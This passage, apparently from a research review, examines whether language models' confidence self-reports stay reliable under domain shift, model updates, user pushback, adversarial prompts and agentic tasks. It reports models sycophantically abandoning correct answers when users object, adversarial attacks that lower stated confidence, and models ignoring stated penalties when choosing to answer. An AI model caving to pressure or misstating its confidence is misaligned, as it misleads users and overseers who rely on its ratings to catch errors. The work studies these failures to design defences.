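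The probe's calibration error rose from 0.12 on mathematics to 0.71 on code. The model got 77% of the code problems right, so overconfidence could account for an error of at most 0.23. The probe must have given most of the right answers a very low score, averaging around 6%. A gate based on it would have released few errors, but it would also have blocked nearly all of the model's working code and sent it to reviewers.

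The probe had a lower calibration error than the trained self-report on factual questions, 0.21 compared with 0.26. The self-report's AUROC on mathematics was also unusually low at this model size; the 3-billion-parameter version reached 0.88 on mathematics, 0.67 on code and 0.73 on factual questions. Some of the mathematics tests are small, and Li and colleagues warn that results on them vary between training runs. Training on the questions an operator expects would presumably help the probe too. Still, the results are evidence against treating a probe as a safe replacement for a self-report when the subject may change.

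An operator who retrains a model's confidence on a new subject should also keep rewarding correct answers. When Li and colleagues trained a model first on accuracy and then only on confidence, it learned to reply that it needed more context and to state a confidence of 0.003. That confidence is almost perfectly calibrated, because a reply that doesn't answer the question counts as wrong.

### Languages, and corrections that stop working

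Correcting the ratings afterwards takes fewer resources than retraining. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, tested a correction that needs no answer key. They ask a model each calibration question twice and record whether the two answers agree. One result provides little information, but results pooled over hundreds of questions show how often the model would repeat an answer with a given score. In use, the model answers only once, and the system converts that answer's score into an expected rate of agreement. The method therefore relies on the model's behaviour rather than a self-report.

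They compared three versions of this against confidence stated in words. The simplest corrects the model's token probabilities. A fuller version trains a small predictor on the model's hidden state and then corrects the predictor's output. The third trains the predictor on a separate model's representation of the question and answer instead, for cases where the operator can't access the original model's hidden state.

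For the language test, the researchers grouped mathematics problems in eight languages by language (Romance and others, for instance), then calibrated on one group and tested on the other. They also calibrated on one set of questions and tested on another, using two sets of mathematics problems and three sets of factual questions. The table gives average calibration errors.

| | New languages | New mathematics set | New factual set |
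|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, no correction | 0.175 | 0.135 | 0.398 |
| Token probabilities, no correction | 0.135 | 0.101 | 0.290 |
| Token probabilities, corrected | 0.081 | 0.140 | 0.180 |
| Trained predictor, corrected | 0.076 | 0.095 | 0.157 |

When the calibration and test questions came from the same set, the correction cut the error of token probabilities on mathematics from 0.102 to 0.045. On the other mathematics set, it raised the error to 0.140, so the operator would have done better to leave the scores uncorrected. The trained predictor held up better, although its error on mathematics also rose, from 0.046 to 0.095. These figures mostly measure calibration, since they don't include AUROCs.

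Stated confidence did about equally badly with and without a shift, because the researchers hadn't fitted it to any of the datasets. But anyone who uses it with a threshold has to fit that threshold to a dataset, so a shift could still make the results worse. The averages don't show whether stated confidence is less reliable in some languages than in others, which an operator with users in many countries would need to know.

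Temperature scaling, a common correction that makes all of a model's probabilities less extreme by the same factor, has a similar weakness. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) found that the correction removed only part of the overconfidence in a model's token probabilities when the questions changed. High-confidence answers were still right less often than predicted.

### Replacing the model

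A newer model usually answers more questions correctly, but its ratings could still be less reliable, so keeping the old threshold may not lead to fewer errors. ffrench-Constant and colleagues found that the most accurate of their fifteen models was not the best calibrated.

Further training of the same model can also make its stated confidence worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Finlay and colleagues trained versions of their two models with a reward for correct answers and none for calibration. The 30B model's accuracy on mathematics rose from 75% to 83%, while its AUROC fell from 0.61 to 0.53. The 7B model's accuracy rose from 76% to 79%, but its AUROC fell from 0.64 to 0.50, which is chance, so any threshold on its stated confidence would have stopped working. The loss isn't inevitable. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B in the same way and found almost no change in discrimination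 on mathematics (0.72 before and 0.73 after). Because an operator can't tell in advance which will happen, they should retune the threshold after every update.

### What a guarantee assumes

Some methods promise an error rate in advance. Conformal methods, the best-known family, choose a threshold from labelled calibration cases and come with a proof that holds for any model and any rating, however poor. For a gate, one such promise works as follows. Take $n$ calibration cases and let $k(\tau)$ be the number of wrong answers with a rating above $\tau$. Choose the lowest $\tau$ for which

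$$\frac{k(\tau)+1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

Then a new case with rating $s_{n+1}$ and result $y_{n+1}$ (1 if right, 0 if wrong) satisfies

$$P\big(s_{n+1} > \tau \ \text{ and } \ y_{n+1} = 0\big) \le \alpha$$

The system releases a wrong answer in at most a share $\alpha$ of all cases. The proof requires the calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. The new case is then no more likely than any other to be a released error.

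In the worked example, $n$ is 1,000 and the gate releases 100 wrong answers, so the method guarantees an error rate of at most $101/1001$, or about 10.1%. After the shift, the gate releases 200 or 300 wrong answers in 1,000 cases, about two or three times the guaranteed rate. The mathematics is still correct, but the guarantee doesn't apply to the new cases because they are no longer exchangeable with the old ones. Even without a shift, the guarantee covers only the average over all cases. Errors might be 2% in one subject and 30% in another, so a change in the mix of subjects can be enough to push the average above the guaranteed rate.

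Zollo and colleagues prove a different guarantee, which concerns calibration. Let $E$ be the average gap between the confidence their method reports and the rate at which the model would repeat its answer. For some fixed constant $K$ and any $\delta$ between 0 and 1,

$$P\!\left(E \le K\,n^{-1/6}\sqrt{\log(n/\delta)}\right) \ge 1-\delta$$

provided that the calibration and test cases come independently from the same distribution. The researchers point out that shift cancels this guarantee as well. It is also weak in practice. Leaving aside the logarithm, it takes 64 times as many calibration cases to halve the bound, and the researchers say that the bound is loose at the sample sizes they used. It also covers agreement and not correctness, so a model that repeats the same mistake every time could satisfy it with high confidence in wrong answers.

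Tests under distribution shift show that a method can still do fairly well after its guarantee no longer applies. But the operator then has only test results to rely on, and those come from a different shift than the one the operator faces.

### Why combinations of ratings need local labels

An operator will want to combine the several ratings in a structured self-report. Bhattacharyya and colleagues found that plain averaging lowered the AUROC by 0.07 to 0.12 compared with confidence alone. Methods that use labelled answers to learn how to weigh the ratings did better. The best of them, gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, raised the AUROC by 0.05 to 0.17.

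Those gains come from fitting the weights to particular tasks, and the best weights can change with the task. Bhattacharyya and colleagues found that effort predicts failure best on reasoning tasks, while confidence or ability is more often the best predictor on recall tasks. Suppose an operator finds that confidence minus effort is the best score on mathematics problems. A right answer with confidence 9 and effort 3 scores 6, and a wrong one with confidence 9 and effort 7 scores 2. The system then starts to receive factual questions. The model correctly lists the members of a large committee with confidence 9 and effort 7, so that answer scores 2. It gets a date wrong with confidence 7 and effort 1, so that answer scores 6. The combined score ranks the wrong answer above the right one, although confidence alone would have ranked them correctly.

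A flexible method might also learn which patterns of ratings go with which task. If one task in the training data has 90% accuracy and another 10%, recognising the task is enough to predict most of the errors, but this doesn't help on a task that wasn't in the data. Cross-validation, which fits the weights on some answers and tests them on others, doesn't expose the problem if both sets contain the same tasks. The labelled cases have to resemble the ones the system will be used on, and an operator who can't get labels for such cases may be safer with a single rating.

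### The missing test of effort and ability

All of these shift tests concern confidence or outside predictors. No published study appears to have set a threshold on effort or ability ratings in one domain and tested it in another. Bhattacharyya and colleagues did compare standard tasks with hard ones, using the rating with the highest AUROC for each model. On average, that rating beat confidence by 8 to 10 points on the standard tasks and by 7 to 9 on the hard ones, which suggests that the ratings still rank answers usefully when questions get harder. But the researchers calculated the AUROCs separately for each set of tasks, so the comparison can't show whether an effort rating of 4 means the same thing on both.

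Reported effort might hold up better than reported confidence when the questions change. If effort mostly reflects how hard a question looks, as the earlier evidence suggests, models should report more of it on harder questions, and a fixed threshold would release fewer of those answers. The threshold would still fail on questions that look easy to the model but are hard, and a test is needed to tell which effect is larger.

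Bhattacharyya and colleagues' data, which cover eight domains, would be enough for a first test of whether thresholds carry over to new domains. A researcher would set a threshold for each rating on seven domains, aiming for 75% selective accuracy, and apply it unchanged to the eighth, then choose a new threshold using labels from that domain. If the new threshold restores the target accuracy at a similar coverage, only the threshold needed to change. If no threshold restores it without withholding far more answers, the cause could be either harder questions or worse discrimination, and comparing $\pi$, $H$ and $F$ between the domains would show which. Repeating this with each domain left out in turn would give eight results each for effort, ability, confidence and their learned combination. The researcher could also use the same data to test whether thresholds set on standard tasks work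 on hard ones. Testing on translated questions and a newer version of each model would cover two more of the shifts that deployed systems face.

### Noticing a shift in use

Even if a system does well on such a test, its traffic may change in ways the test didn't cover, so the operator has to keep checking its answers. Reviewers already see the answers that the gate withholds, but labels from those cases don't measure errors among the answers it releases, so someone also has to check a random sample of those. With 100 checks, the measured accuracy will usually be within about 7 points of the true figure, which is close enough to detect a fall from 86% to 63%. Detecting a fall to 80% with similar confidence would take about 400 checks. Sampling each subject and language separately would keep the overall average from hiding bad results for a small group of users.

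Coverage gives an earlier warning because it needs no labels. In the worked example, the gate released 70% of answers before the shift. If questions get harder and the gate still releases the same shares of right and wrong answers, coverage falls to 54%. The operator can then estimate the share of right answers from

$$\pi = \frac{\text{coverage} - F}{H - F}$$

which gives the correct figure, 40%. But the formula assumes that $H$ and $F$ haven't changed. If the gate now releases half the wrong answers, coverage is 64%, and the formula puts the share of right answers at 59% and selective accuracy at 79%. The true figures are 40% and 53%. A drop in coverage is a good reason to check more answers by hand, but an estimate based on coverage alone can be badly wrong when the rating has lost discrimination.

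A model update is easier to handle because the operator usually knows when it will happen. The operator can keep a set of recent labelled questions, run the new version on them before the switch, and compare its AUROC and selective accuracy with the old version's. This works only if the provider announces updates and lets customers stay on the old version until the test is complete.

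## Whether self-reports hold up under pressure and adversarial prompts

A model's ratings can change even when the questions stay the same, because the model generates its self-report from the text it is given. This text usually includes the operator's instructions, the conversation so far and any retrieved documents. The model generates its answer from much of the same text, so anyone who writes part of that text can influence both the answer and the rating that should catch errors in it.

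Most influence on a model's self-reported ratings is unintended. An operator can shift a rating by rewording a question, reordering the items or giving the model a persona, and a user can shift it by disagreeing with an answer they think is wrong. An attacker, by contrast, chooses words to change the rating.

In both cases, the harm depends on whether the rating rises or falls. False reassurance is a high rating on a wrong answer, which lets the error through. False alarm is a low rating on a right answer, which wastes a reviewer's time. The gate in the worked example released 600 of 700 right answers and 100 of 300 wrong ones. If higher ratings on wrong answers led the gate to release 200 of them, selective accuracy would fall from 86% to 75%. If lower ratings on all answers led the gate to release only 300 right answers and 50 wrong ones, selective accuracy would stay at 86%, but reviewers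 would get 650 cases instead of 300.

### Item order and wording

Reordering the questions is enough to change a model's answers about itself. For *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues collected over two million responses, mostly from 25 open models with 1 billion to 685 billion parameters. The models rated themselves from 1 to 5 on 71 statements from two personality questionnaires, presented in 250 random orders. In the main runs, the researchers set the temperature to 0 to minimise randomness, so differences between runs came from the order.

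Larger models varied less, but even those with more than 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3 points. A model that answered 4 in nine out of ten orders and 5 in the tenth would have a standard deviation of 0.3. Such modest variation would matter to a gate only when a rating is close to the threshold. Questionnaires are limited evidence for Tosato and colleagues' conclusion that current models may lack the foundations for consistent behaviour.

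The order of the statements affected the answers only when the model could see its earlier answers. Seeing earlier answers made models with fewer than 50 billion parameters much less consistent and the four larger models more consistent. Rewording the statements had a clear effect only on the larger models. Reasoning before answering usually made the answers vary more from run to run, even though most of the models with available token probabilities became more certain of each answer.

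Ratings of a particular answer may be steadier than personality scores, because Bhattacharyya and colleagues got much the same effort and confidence ratings whether they asked for them one at a time or all together. Still, an operator should fix the wording and order of the items before setting a threshold, and set the threshold again after changing either.

### Stated intentions and actual behaviour

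Some self-reports match a model's behaviour only because the report is in the model's context when it acts. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) tested this on eleven models in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*. Earlier studies had mostly asked about broad personality traits, which predict particular actions poorly even in people. The researchers added questions based on the theory of planned behaviour, a psychological theory that predicts an action from a person's intention to do it. An example is whether the model intends to turn over cards carefully in a particular card game, rather than whether it is cautious in general.

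Each model answered the questions and did four tasks. The card game measured risk-taking. The sycophancy task was modelled on Solomon Asch's experiments, in which a person faces a majority that gives a wrong answer. The honesty task measured how well the model's stated confidence was calibrated over two stages, and the last task measured implicit bias. The models received no instruction to act as they had said they would.

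The researchers repeated this under 54 combinations of conditions for each model, varying the temperature and system prompt, among other things. They calculated whether a model behaved differently in the conditions where it had reported differently. They ran two versions, one with the questions and the task in the same conversation and one with them in separate conversations.

| Task | Report and behaviour, same conversation | Report and behaviour, separate conversations | Report, one version against the other | Behaviour, one version against the other |
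|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.59 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.52 | 0.98 |

Within one conversation, self-reports and behavior had an average correlation of 0.40 when the implicit bias task was excluded, similar to the figure for people. Even within one conversation, answers to questions about broad traits predicted almost nothing about behavior. On the implicit bias task, models gave more stereotyped responses in the conditions where they had stated a stronger intention to avoid bias.

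The correlation between reported and actual sycophancy vanished when the task moved to a separate conversation. The models' reports stayed fairly similar, but their behaviour changed completely. In one large Qwen model, behaviour in the two versions correlated at −0.96, so the conditions in which it conformed most with the questionnaire present tended to be those in which it conformed least without it. Kocielnik and colleagues attribute this to priming, saying that a model asked to evaluate a way of acting tends to adopt it, even without being told to. The questionnaire therefore worked as a weak instruction that affected behaviour only while it was in the conversation.

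Behaviour that depends less on the immediate text was more predictable. The honesty result is the most encouraging for confidence ratings, since most of the correlation remained across separate conversations. But the researchers call it provisional, because one of their checks for response style did not suit that task. When they pooled all the tasks, only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B still had a clearly positive correlation across separate conversations.

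Giving the model a persona did not restore the match between its reports and its behaviour. The 30 personas tested made reports more consistent between conversations in three quarters of the model-task combinations. Yet the correlation between reports and behaviour across separate conversations rose only to 0.09 for sycophancy, and it fell from 0.53 to 0.38 for honesty. A likely reason is that a persona shapes how a model describes itself on any questionnaire, while its behaviour still depends on the task. *The Personality Illusion*, an earlier study by several of the same researchers, also found that personas steered self-reports but had little or inconsistent effect on behaviour. A company that gives its assistant a careful persona may therefore get reports that sound more careful even though the assistant works no more carefully than before.

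Kocielnik and colleagues recommend questions more specific to the task, but better questions may not be enough to make self-reports match behaviour. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) used 300 items written for language models, covering habits such as agreeing too readily and refusing too often. Only the models' reports about their verbosity matched their behaviour.

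### When a user disagrees

A user's disagreement can change a model's answer as well as its rating. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Laban and colleagues in which models reversed about 46% of their answers after being asked "are you sure?", and accuracy fell by 17% on average. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of doubt from that of being offered another answer.

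*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) separates them by keeping the first answer fixed and changing only the user's next message. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B on 200 trivia questions, of which it first got 119 right and 81 wrong.

| The user's next message | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost | Average change in stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks again | 0 | 5 | −0.10 |
| Agrees | 2 | 8 | −0.10 |
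| Says the answer is wrong, with no alternative | 12 | 71 | −0.16 |
| States a wrong answer | 1 | 77 | −0.14 |
| States the right answer | 57 | 10 | −0.08 |

The model mostly adopted whatever answer the user stated, right or wrong. When the user expressed doubt without offering an alternative, the model changed right answers to wrong ones six times as often as it corrected wrong ones. The tendency to adopt the user's stated answer held across most of the models and datasets that Tran tested, though all the models were small or mid-sized open ones.

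Stated confidence fell even when the user agreed, so a drop didn't mean that the answer had got worse. The drop was also specific to this model, as Phi-4's stated confidence rose after all four main kinds of message. Operators therefore can't assume that pushback will cause false alarms in one model just because it did in another.

Tran also tested what happens when a model may decline to answer. Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 94% of the questions it had got wrong twice, but it also abstained needlessly on 62% of those it had got right twice. About 90% of its answers would be correct, up from 58%, but it would answer only a quarter of the questions.

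A persuasive message can also make other signals less reliable. After messages that challenged Qwen2.5-7B's answer and offered a wrong one, the AUROC of its token probabilities fell from 0.85 to 0.63, and that of a probe on its activations fell from 0.85 to 0.65. The probe was not independent of the conversation, because the user's message influenced the activations it read. But when the model had to judge its current answer true or false, the probability it gave to "true" still separated right answers from wrong ones well, with an AUROC of 0.86. The AUROC of its stated confidence rose from 0.56 to 0.73.

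Studies conflict on whether persuasive messages make a model's stated confidence less well calibrated. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* that one such message raised calibration error from 22% to 42% in Llama 3.1 8B, and from 44% to 58% in Qwen2.5-7B. Tran tested the same Qwen model on the same trivia collection and found that the error fell from 50% to 38%. The model in Tran's test started out badly underconfident, and both its confidence and its accuracy fell. The studies used different messages, and the way they asked for confidence probably matters too. An operator would have to test its own prompts to know which result to expect.

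A model's answer can also become wrong while its confidence rises. Zhang and colleagues found this in 23.7% of the conversations in which confidence, here measured from token probabilities, had increased. They also trained a probe to predict accuracy at each turn. Unlike Tran's probe, which learned only from first answers, theirs learned from labelled conversations that included persuasion. On the trivia questions, its error after the persuasive message was 2% for Llama and 3% for Qwen. These results don't show whether the probe would hold up against kinds of persuasion that were not in its training data.

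### Why contradiction counts for too much

Changing one's mind after a challenge can be reasonable, so researchers need a standard for how much to change. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) used Bayes' rule as that standard in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*. They asked a model to choose between two latitudes for a city, then told it another model's choice and stated accuracy.

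Suppose the model is 80% confident and an adviser who is right 70% of the time picks the other option. The model's confidence in its own choice should become

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.3}{0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.7} \approx 0.63$$

so it should keep its answer. Gemma 3 12B reacted to opposing advice about 2.6 times as strongly as the rule allows. A fall that much larger would take its confidence to about 0.37, and it would switch. It gave supporting advice nearly the correct weight.

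Showing the model its own earlier answer had the opposite effect, raising its confidence by 0.21 on average and reducing how often it changed its answer from 33% to 13%. When the researchers hid the earlier answer and gave no advice, the model's confidence was almost perfectly calibrated. They found similar biases in GPT-4o. These models are now old. The researchers also measured confidence from token probabilities, so confidence ratings that a model states might respond differently.

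Models also yield more readily when they start out unsure. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) argues that the usual measures overstate sycophancy because they don't separate these cases from those in which a model gives up an answer it was certain of. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) likewise found that models with lower initial confidence were easier to persuade, and that their confidence fell over several rounds before the answer changed. An operator could store the model's confidence rating from before the user objected and send the case to a reviewer if a low-confidence answer then changes.

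In the same study, however, models became easier to persuade in 12 of 18 combinations of model and dataset when they had to state a confidence score with each answer during the argument.

### How much current models follow the user

Most of these pushback results come from small or older models. Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, tested 18 models, including current flagships, on 349 claims. They wrote messages that expressed different degrees of belief in each claim but added no new evidence. Other models then estimated how strongly each message and each reply supported the claim. Writing $v$ for the support in the user's message and $c$ for the support in the reply, they fitted

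$$\log\frac{c}{1-c} = \alpha + \beta \log\frac{v}{1-v}$$

and multiplied $\beta$ by 100 to get the score. A score of 0 means that the model's support for a claim doesn't depend on the user's.

In ordinary conversation, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored about 0 for susceptibility to the user's opinion, and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 28. At GLM-5.2's score, a reply that would otherwise treat a claim as a toss-up would go from about 40% to 60% support as the user's support rose from 20% to 80%. So models no longer all shift toward the user's opinion in conversation. But every model followed the user more when the message assigned a task that took the claim for granted. Flagship models then scored between 17 and 70, with Fable 5 at 19.

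The Pander Score measures the model's answer, not the model's rating of it. It is still relevant to structured reports because a checklist of instructions could miss an answer that accepts a false premise. A model that writes such an answer as requested can truthfully mark every instruction as met, unless the checklist has a separate item for factual accuracy.

### Deliberate manipulation, and what each defence protects

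*On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (Obadinma and Zhu, 2025) found that attacks could reduce average stated confidence by up to 30% and often changed the answers as well. It tested older models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Llama 3. Lower confidence produces false alarms. An attacker who wants the system to release a wrong answer needs stated confidence to stay high, so these results don't measure the risk of false reassurance.

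Asking for the rating in a separate call keeps the rest of the conversation from influencing it. If a user has talked the model into a wrong date, a new call can leave out the user's arguments and show the model only the question and the date. Asking for each item in its own call also removes the effect of item order. Kocielnik and colleagues recommend eliciting the prediction and the behaviour in separate conversations, so that the report can't prime the behaviour.

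A separate call for the rating still has to include the answer being rated. The prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) includes the question and the model's previous answer, labeled as its own, with instructions to choose one of ten phrases from "No chance" to "Almost certain". That label could inflate the rating if Kumaran and colleagues' result applies to stated confidence. An operator could test a version that doesn't say who wrote the answer. A separate call gives no protection if the manipulative text is in the question or in a document the model needs to judge the answer. It also needs its own threshold, since its ratings can differ from those given in the first call.

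Accepting report requests only from the system message protects against a user who imitates the operator to obtain a confession. This defence works only if the model can tell a real system message from an imitation. The operator can limit the damage from a mistake by having the model report that it refused something, and why, without revealing what it withheld. The defence does not make reports more accurate, because the model still reads everything the user wrote when it answers a genuine request.

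A second model did not write the earlier answer, so it should be less subject to that bias, and it may not share the first model's particular weaknesses. But if it reads the whole conversation, the same persuasive text can influence it, and Meyer and colleagues warn that automatic judges can make correlated errors. Botas and colleagues used two judges from different companies and discarded the roughly one in nine replies on which the judges' estimates differed by more than 0.2. An operator could send such cases to a person instead of discarding them.

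Judges can agree and still be wrong, so the operator should first compare their ratings with human labels. The ratings from Botas and colleagues' judges matched people's ratings of the replies fairly well, with a typical correlation of 0.77. Tran's model judge had the simpler job of marking short answers but failed the accuracy standard Tran had set in advance.

Checking a sample against ground truth is the only one of these defences that doesn't rely on a model's judgement. Retrieved documents are a poor substitute. Tran gave models a sentence from a keyword search. Sentences that contained the right answer corrected 67% to 76% of the models' persistent errors, while those that didn't corrected only 2% to 12% and turned up to 70% of correct answers into wrong ones.

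Random checks can detect a general drop in accuracy, but they often miss a rare attack. If an attacker has manipulated one released answer in a thousand, 400 random checks have only a 33% chance of including a manipulated one. The operator can improve those odds by also checking more of the conversations in which the answer or the rating changed after the user objected.

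## Whether AI agents act on their own assessments when failure is costly

Checking answers after release comes too late if the system has already deleted a file or sent a payment. This risk is greater with an AI agent, a model that works through a task in many steps using tools such as a command line. An agent often decides whether to start a task, whether to continue and when the task is finished. Its self-assessments make those decisions safer only if they are accurate and the agent acts on them. Its report on the finished work must also be true, because the user may not check anything else.

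### When an attempt is worth the risk

Suppose a successful attempt gains $G$, a failed one loses $L$, and declining the task gains nothing. If the chance of success is $p$, an attempt is worth $pG-(1-p)L$ on average, which is positive whenever

$$p > \frac{L}{L+G}$$

If success gains 1 and failure loses 9, a model should attempt a task only when its chance of success is above 0.9. A model that estimates its chance at 0.95 expects to gain 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5, so it should go ahead. But if it succeeds at only 80% of such tasks, it loses 1 on average, because 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1. The model decides correctly given its estimate, but it overestimates its chance of success.

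The same overconfidence does no harm when a failure loses only as much as a success gains. The bar for attempting the task is then a 50% chance of success, so the model should attempt it whether its chance is 95% or 80%. An overestimate leads to a bad decision only when the bar lies between the true chance and the estimate. Larger losses from failure raise the bar into the range where overconfident models put most of their estimates.

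Declining can also have a value of its own. If it is worth $a$, the rule becomes

$$p > \frac{L+a}{L+G}$$

where $a$ is positive if the user values an honest "I don't know" and negative if each declined task takes up a reviewer's time.

### Contracts with a penalty for failure

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, tested how well models make such decisions. They first asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to predict how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 short Python tasks before trying it. The prompt warned that a failure after a confident prediction would be a very costly mistake. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most did better than chance at telling the tasks they would solve from the ones they would fail. The more capable Claude models were less overconfident, but the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

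The researchers then offered each model nine coding contracts in a row, in 512 different sequences. A correct program earned a dollar and an incorrect one cost a dollar, so the bar was 0.5. The model could decline any contract, and it could see how its earlier ones had turned out. Overall, it was capable of fulfilling half of them. If it accepts a share $H$ of the contracts it can fulfil and a share $F$ of those it can't, its average profit per contract in dollars is

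$$\tfrac{1}{2}H - \tfrac{1}{2}F$$

which is half the score that Zong and colleagues use to judge a gate. A model that accepts everything makes nothing, as does one that declines everything, while perfect choices earn 50 cents per contract.

After failing about half of a run of contracts, all the models still predicted success rates above 50%. GPT-4.1 kept accepting contracts at almost the same rate and made roughly zero profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lowered its predictions only somewhat, but by the fifth contract it was accepting only about half of them, and its profit rose. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also learned to make much more money. Their AUROCs hardly improved, so they had mostly become more cautious, which raised their profits because they could already tell, to some extent, which contracts they would fail.

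Choosing contracts was easier here than it would be in real work, because Barkan and colleagues drew them from 271 tasks that all the original models had solved and 193 that all of them had failed. There were few borderline cases, so a general sense of what is difficult for language models would have been enough to choose well.

Barkan and colleagues describe the models' decisions as approximately rational given their estimates. They grouped the decisions by how much money the model had at the time and found the threshold of estimated success probability that best separated accepted contracts from declined ones in each group. The thresholds matched nearly all the decisions. They were generally above 0.5, which means the models were averse to risk and staked a dollar only when they estimated better than even odds of success.

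The researchers also checked that the thresholds fit a utility function $u$ that rises with wealth $w$, as rational choice requires. But if $p_T$ is the threshold at wealth $w$, their method gives

$$u(w+1)-u(w) = \frac{1-p_T}{p_T}\,\big(u(w)-u(w-1)\big)$$

so the function rises for any thresholds between 0 and 1, and the check can't fail. The evidence therefore shows that the models were consistent, which is weaker than being rational. Even the consistency may owe something to the prompt, which made the model write its estimate and then its decision on the same line. An agent that nobody asks for an estimate might decide differently.

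### When the penalty changes

The contracts always had the same payoffs, so they couldn't show whether a model becomes more careful when the penalty for failure rises. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) varied the penalty for a wrong answer from 0 to 100 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. If a right answer earns 1 and abstaining earns 0, the minimum confidence at which answering is worthwhile rises from 0 to 0.99 over that range. The models abstained about equally often throughout. At high penalties, they did much worse than the best policy based on their stated confidence, so their estimates contained useful information that they didn't use when deciding whether to answer.

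The two studies are compatible. A model may have a habitual level of caution that it applies consistently, whatever the stakes.

Zong and colleagues propose I-CALM, a method meant to make models abstain when they should by changing only the prompt. They ask the model for an answer with a confidence, tell it the payoff is 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know", and give it five principles, such as making no assumptions without evidence. No training or actual reward follows. By the rule above, the confidence threshold for answering is (1 + 0.4)/(1 + 1) = 0.7. After each abstention, the researchers made the model guess anyway to find out whether it would have been wrong. The table gives results for PopQA, a set of factual questions, many about obscure subjects.

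| | GPT-5 mini | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong among answers given, plain question | 53% | 44% | 68% |
| Wrong among answers given, I-CALM | 36% | 32% | 52% |
| Questions answered, I-CALM | 56% | 71% | 45% |
| Errors withheld, I-CALM | 64% | 50% | 69% |
| Right answers kept, I-CALM | 81% | 88% | 81% |

The prompt clearly makes models abstain more, mostly on questions they would have got wrong, but they still don't abstain enough. When GPT-5 mini answered, it was right 64.5% of the time, so under the announced payoffs it averaged 0.29 per answer, less than the 0.4 for abstaining. The other two models also averaged less than 0.4 per answer, so all three would have scored higher by never answering. Overconfidence could explain this, as it did with the contracts.

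Zong and colleagues report that I-CALM scores 28.7% better on average than a program that applies a threshold to stated confidence and answers the same number of questions. The benefit depends heavily on the model, with an 8% loss for GPT-5 mini and gains of 16% for Gemini and 78% for Llama.

They also tested GPT-5 mini with extreme payoffs. The thresholds in the next table follow from the rule, and the first row matches their result for the prompt without the five principles.

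| Right answer | Wrong answer | Abstaining | Bar | Errors withheld | Right answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0.4 | 0.70 | 48% | 90% |
| 100 | −1 | 0.4 | 0.01 | 40% | 94% |
| 1 | −100 | 0.4 | 0.99 | 47% | 91% |
| 1 | −1 | 40 | above 1 | 78% | 68% |

A hundredfold increase in the penalty for errors should have made the model answer only when it was almost certain, but its behaviour hardly changed. A large reward for abstaining had more effect. With that reward the model should never have answered, but it still gave about two thirds of the right answers it otherwise gave.

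An operator therefore shouldn't describe the stakes in a prompt and leave the decision to the model. A program can take the model's stated confidence, correct it using past results and compare it with the minimum required to act. In the opening example, the program would lower 0.95 to 0.80 and decline the task.

### Estimates during long tasks

A long task gives an agent more chances to detect that it is failing. In their third experiment, Barkan and colleagues gave ten OpenAI and Claude models software problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues in public code. Each model had up to 70 tool calls per problem and estimated its chance of success after each call.

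The Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident on average as they worked, though the researchers had expected the estimates to improve as the agents learned more about each problem. Their discrimination improved at first, because their confidence rose quickly on problems they went on to solve, then got worse as their confidence slowly rose on the others too. Most of the OpenAI models became better at discriminating, but only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became much less overconfident. Models that reasoned before acting did no better than those that didn't.

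The newest models in the study, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025. In February 2026, OpenAI released an audit of 138 of the benchmark's problems that models often failed. It found that at least 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems (16% of the benchmark), had tests that reject correct solutions. Some of the apparent overconfidence may therefore reflect correct solutions that the tests marked wrong.

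A later study, *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), found even larger gaps on 100 tasks from a different benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. These tasks typically require changes to several files. A second agent, built on the same model as the agent doing the work, estimated the chance of success before the work began, at points during it and after seeing the finished code.

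| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate, a quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Average estimate, three quarters through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| Average estimate, finished code | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| AUROC, before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC, finished code | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC, finished code, told to find bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

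Here confidence fell during the work, unlike in the Claude Sonnet models' reports on their own progress. This may be because a separate agent was reading the unfinished work. For most models, the fall did not help predict failure, because it was about as large in successful runs as in failed ones. Gemini was a partial exception, as its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64 during the work.

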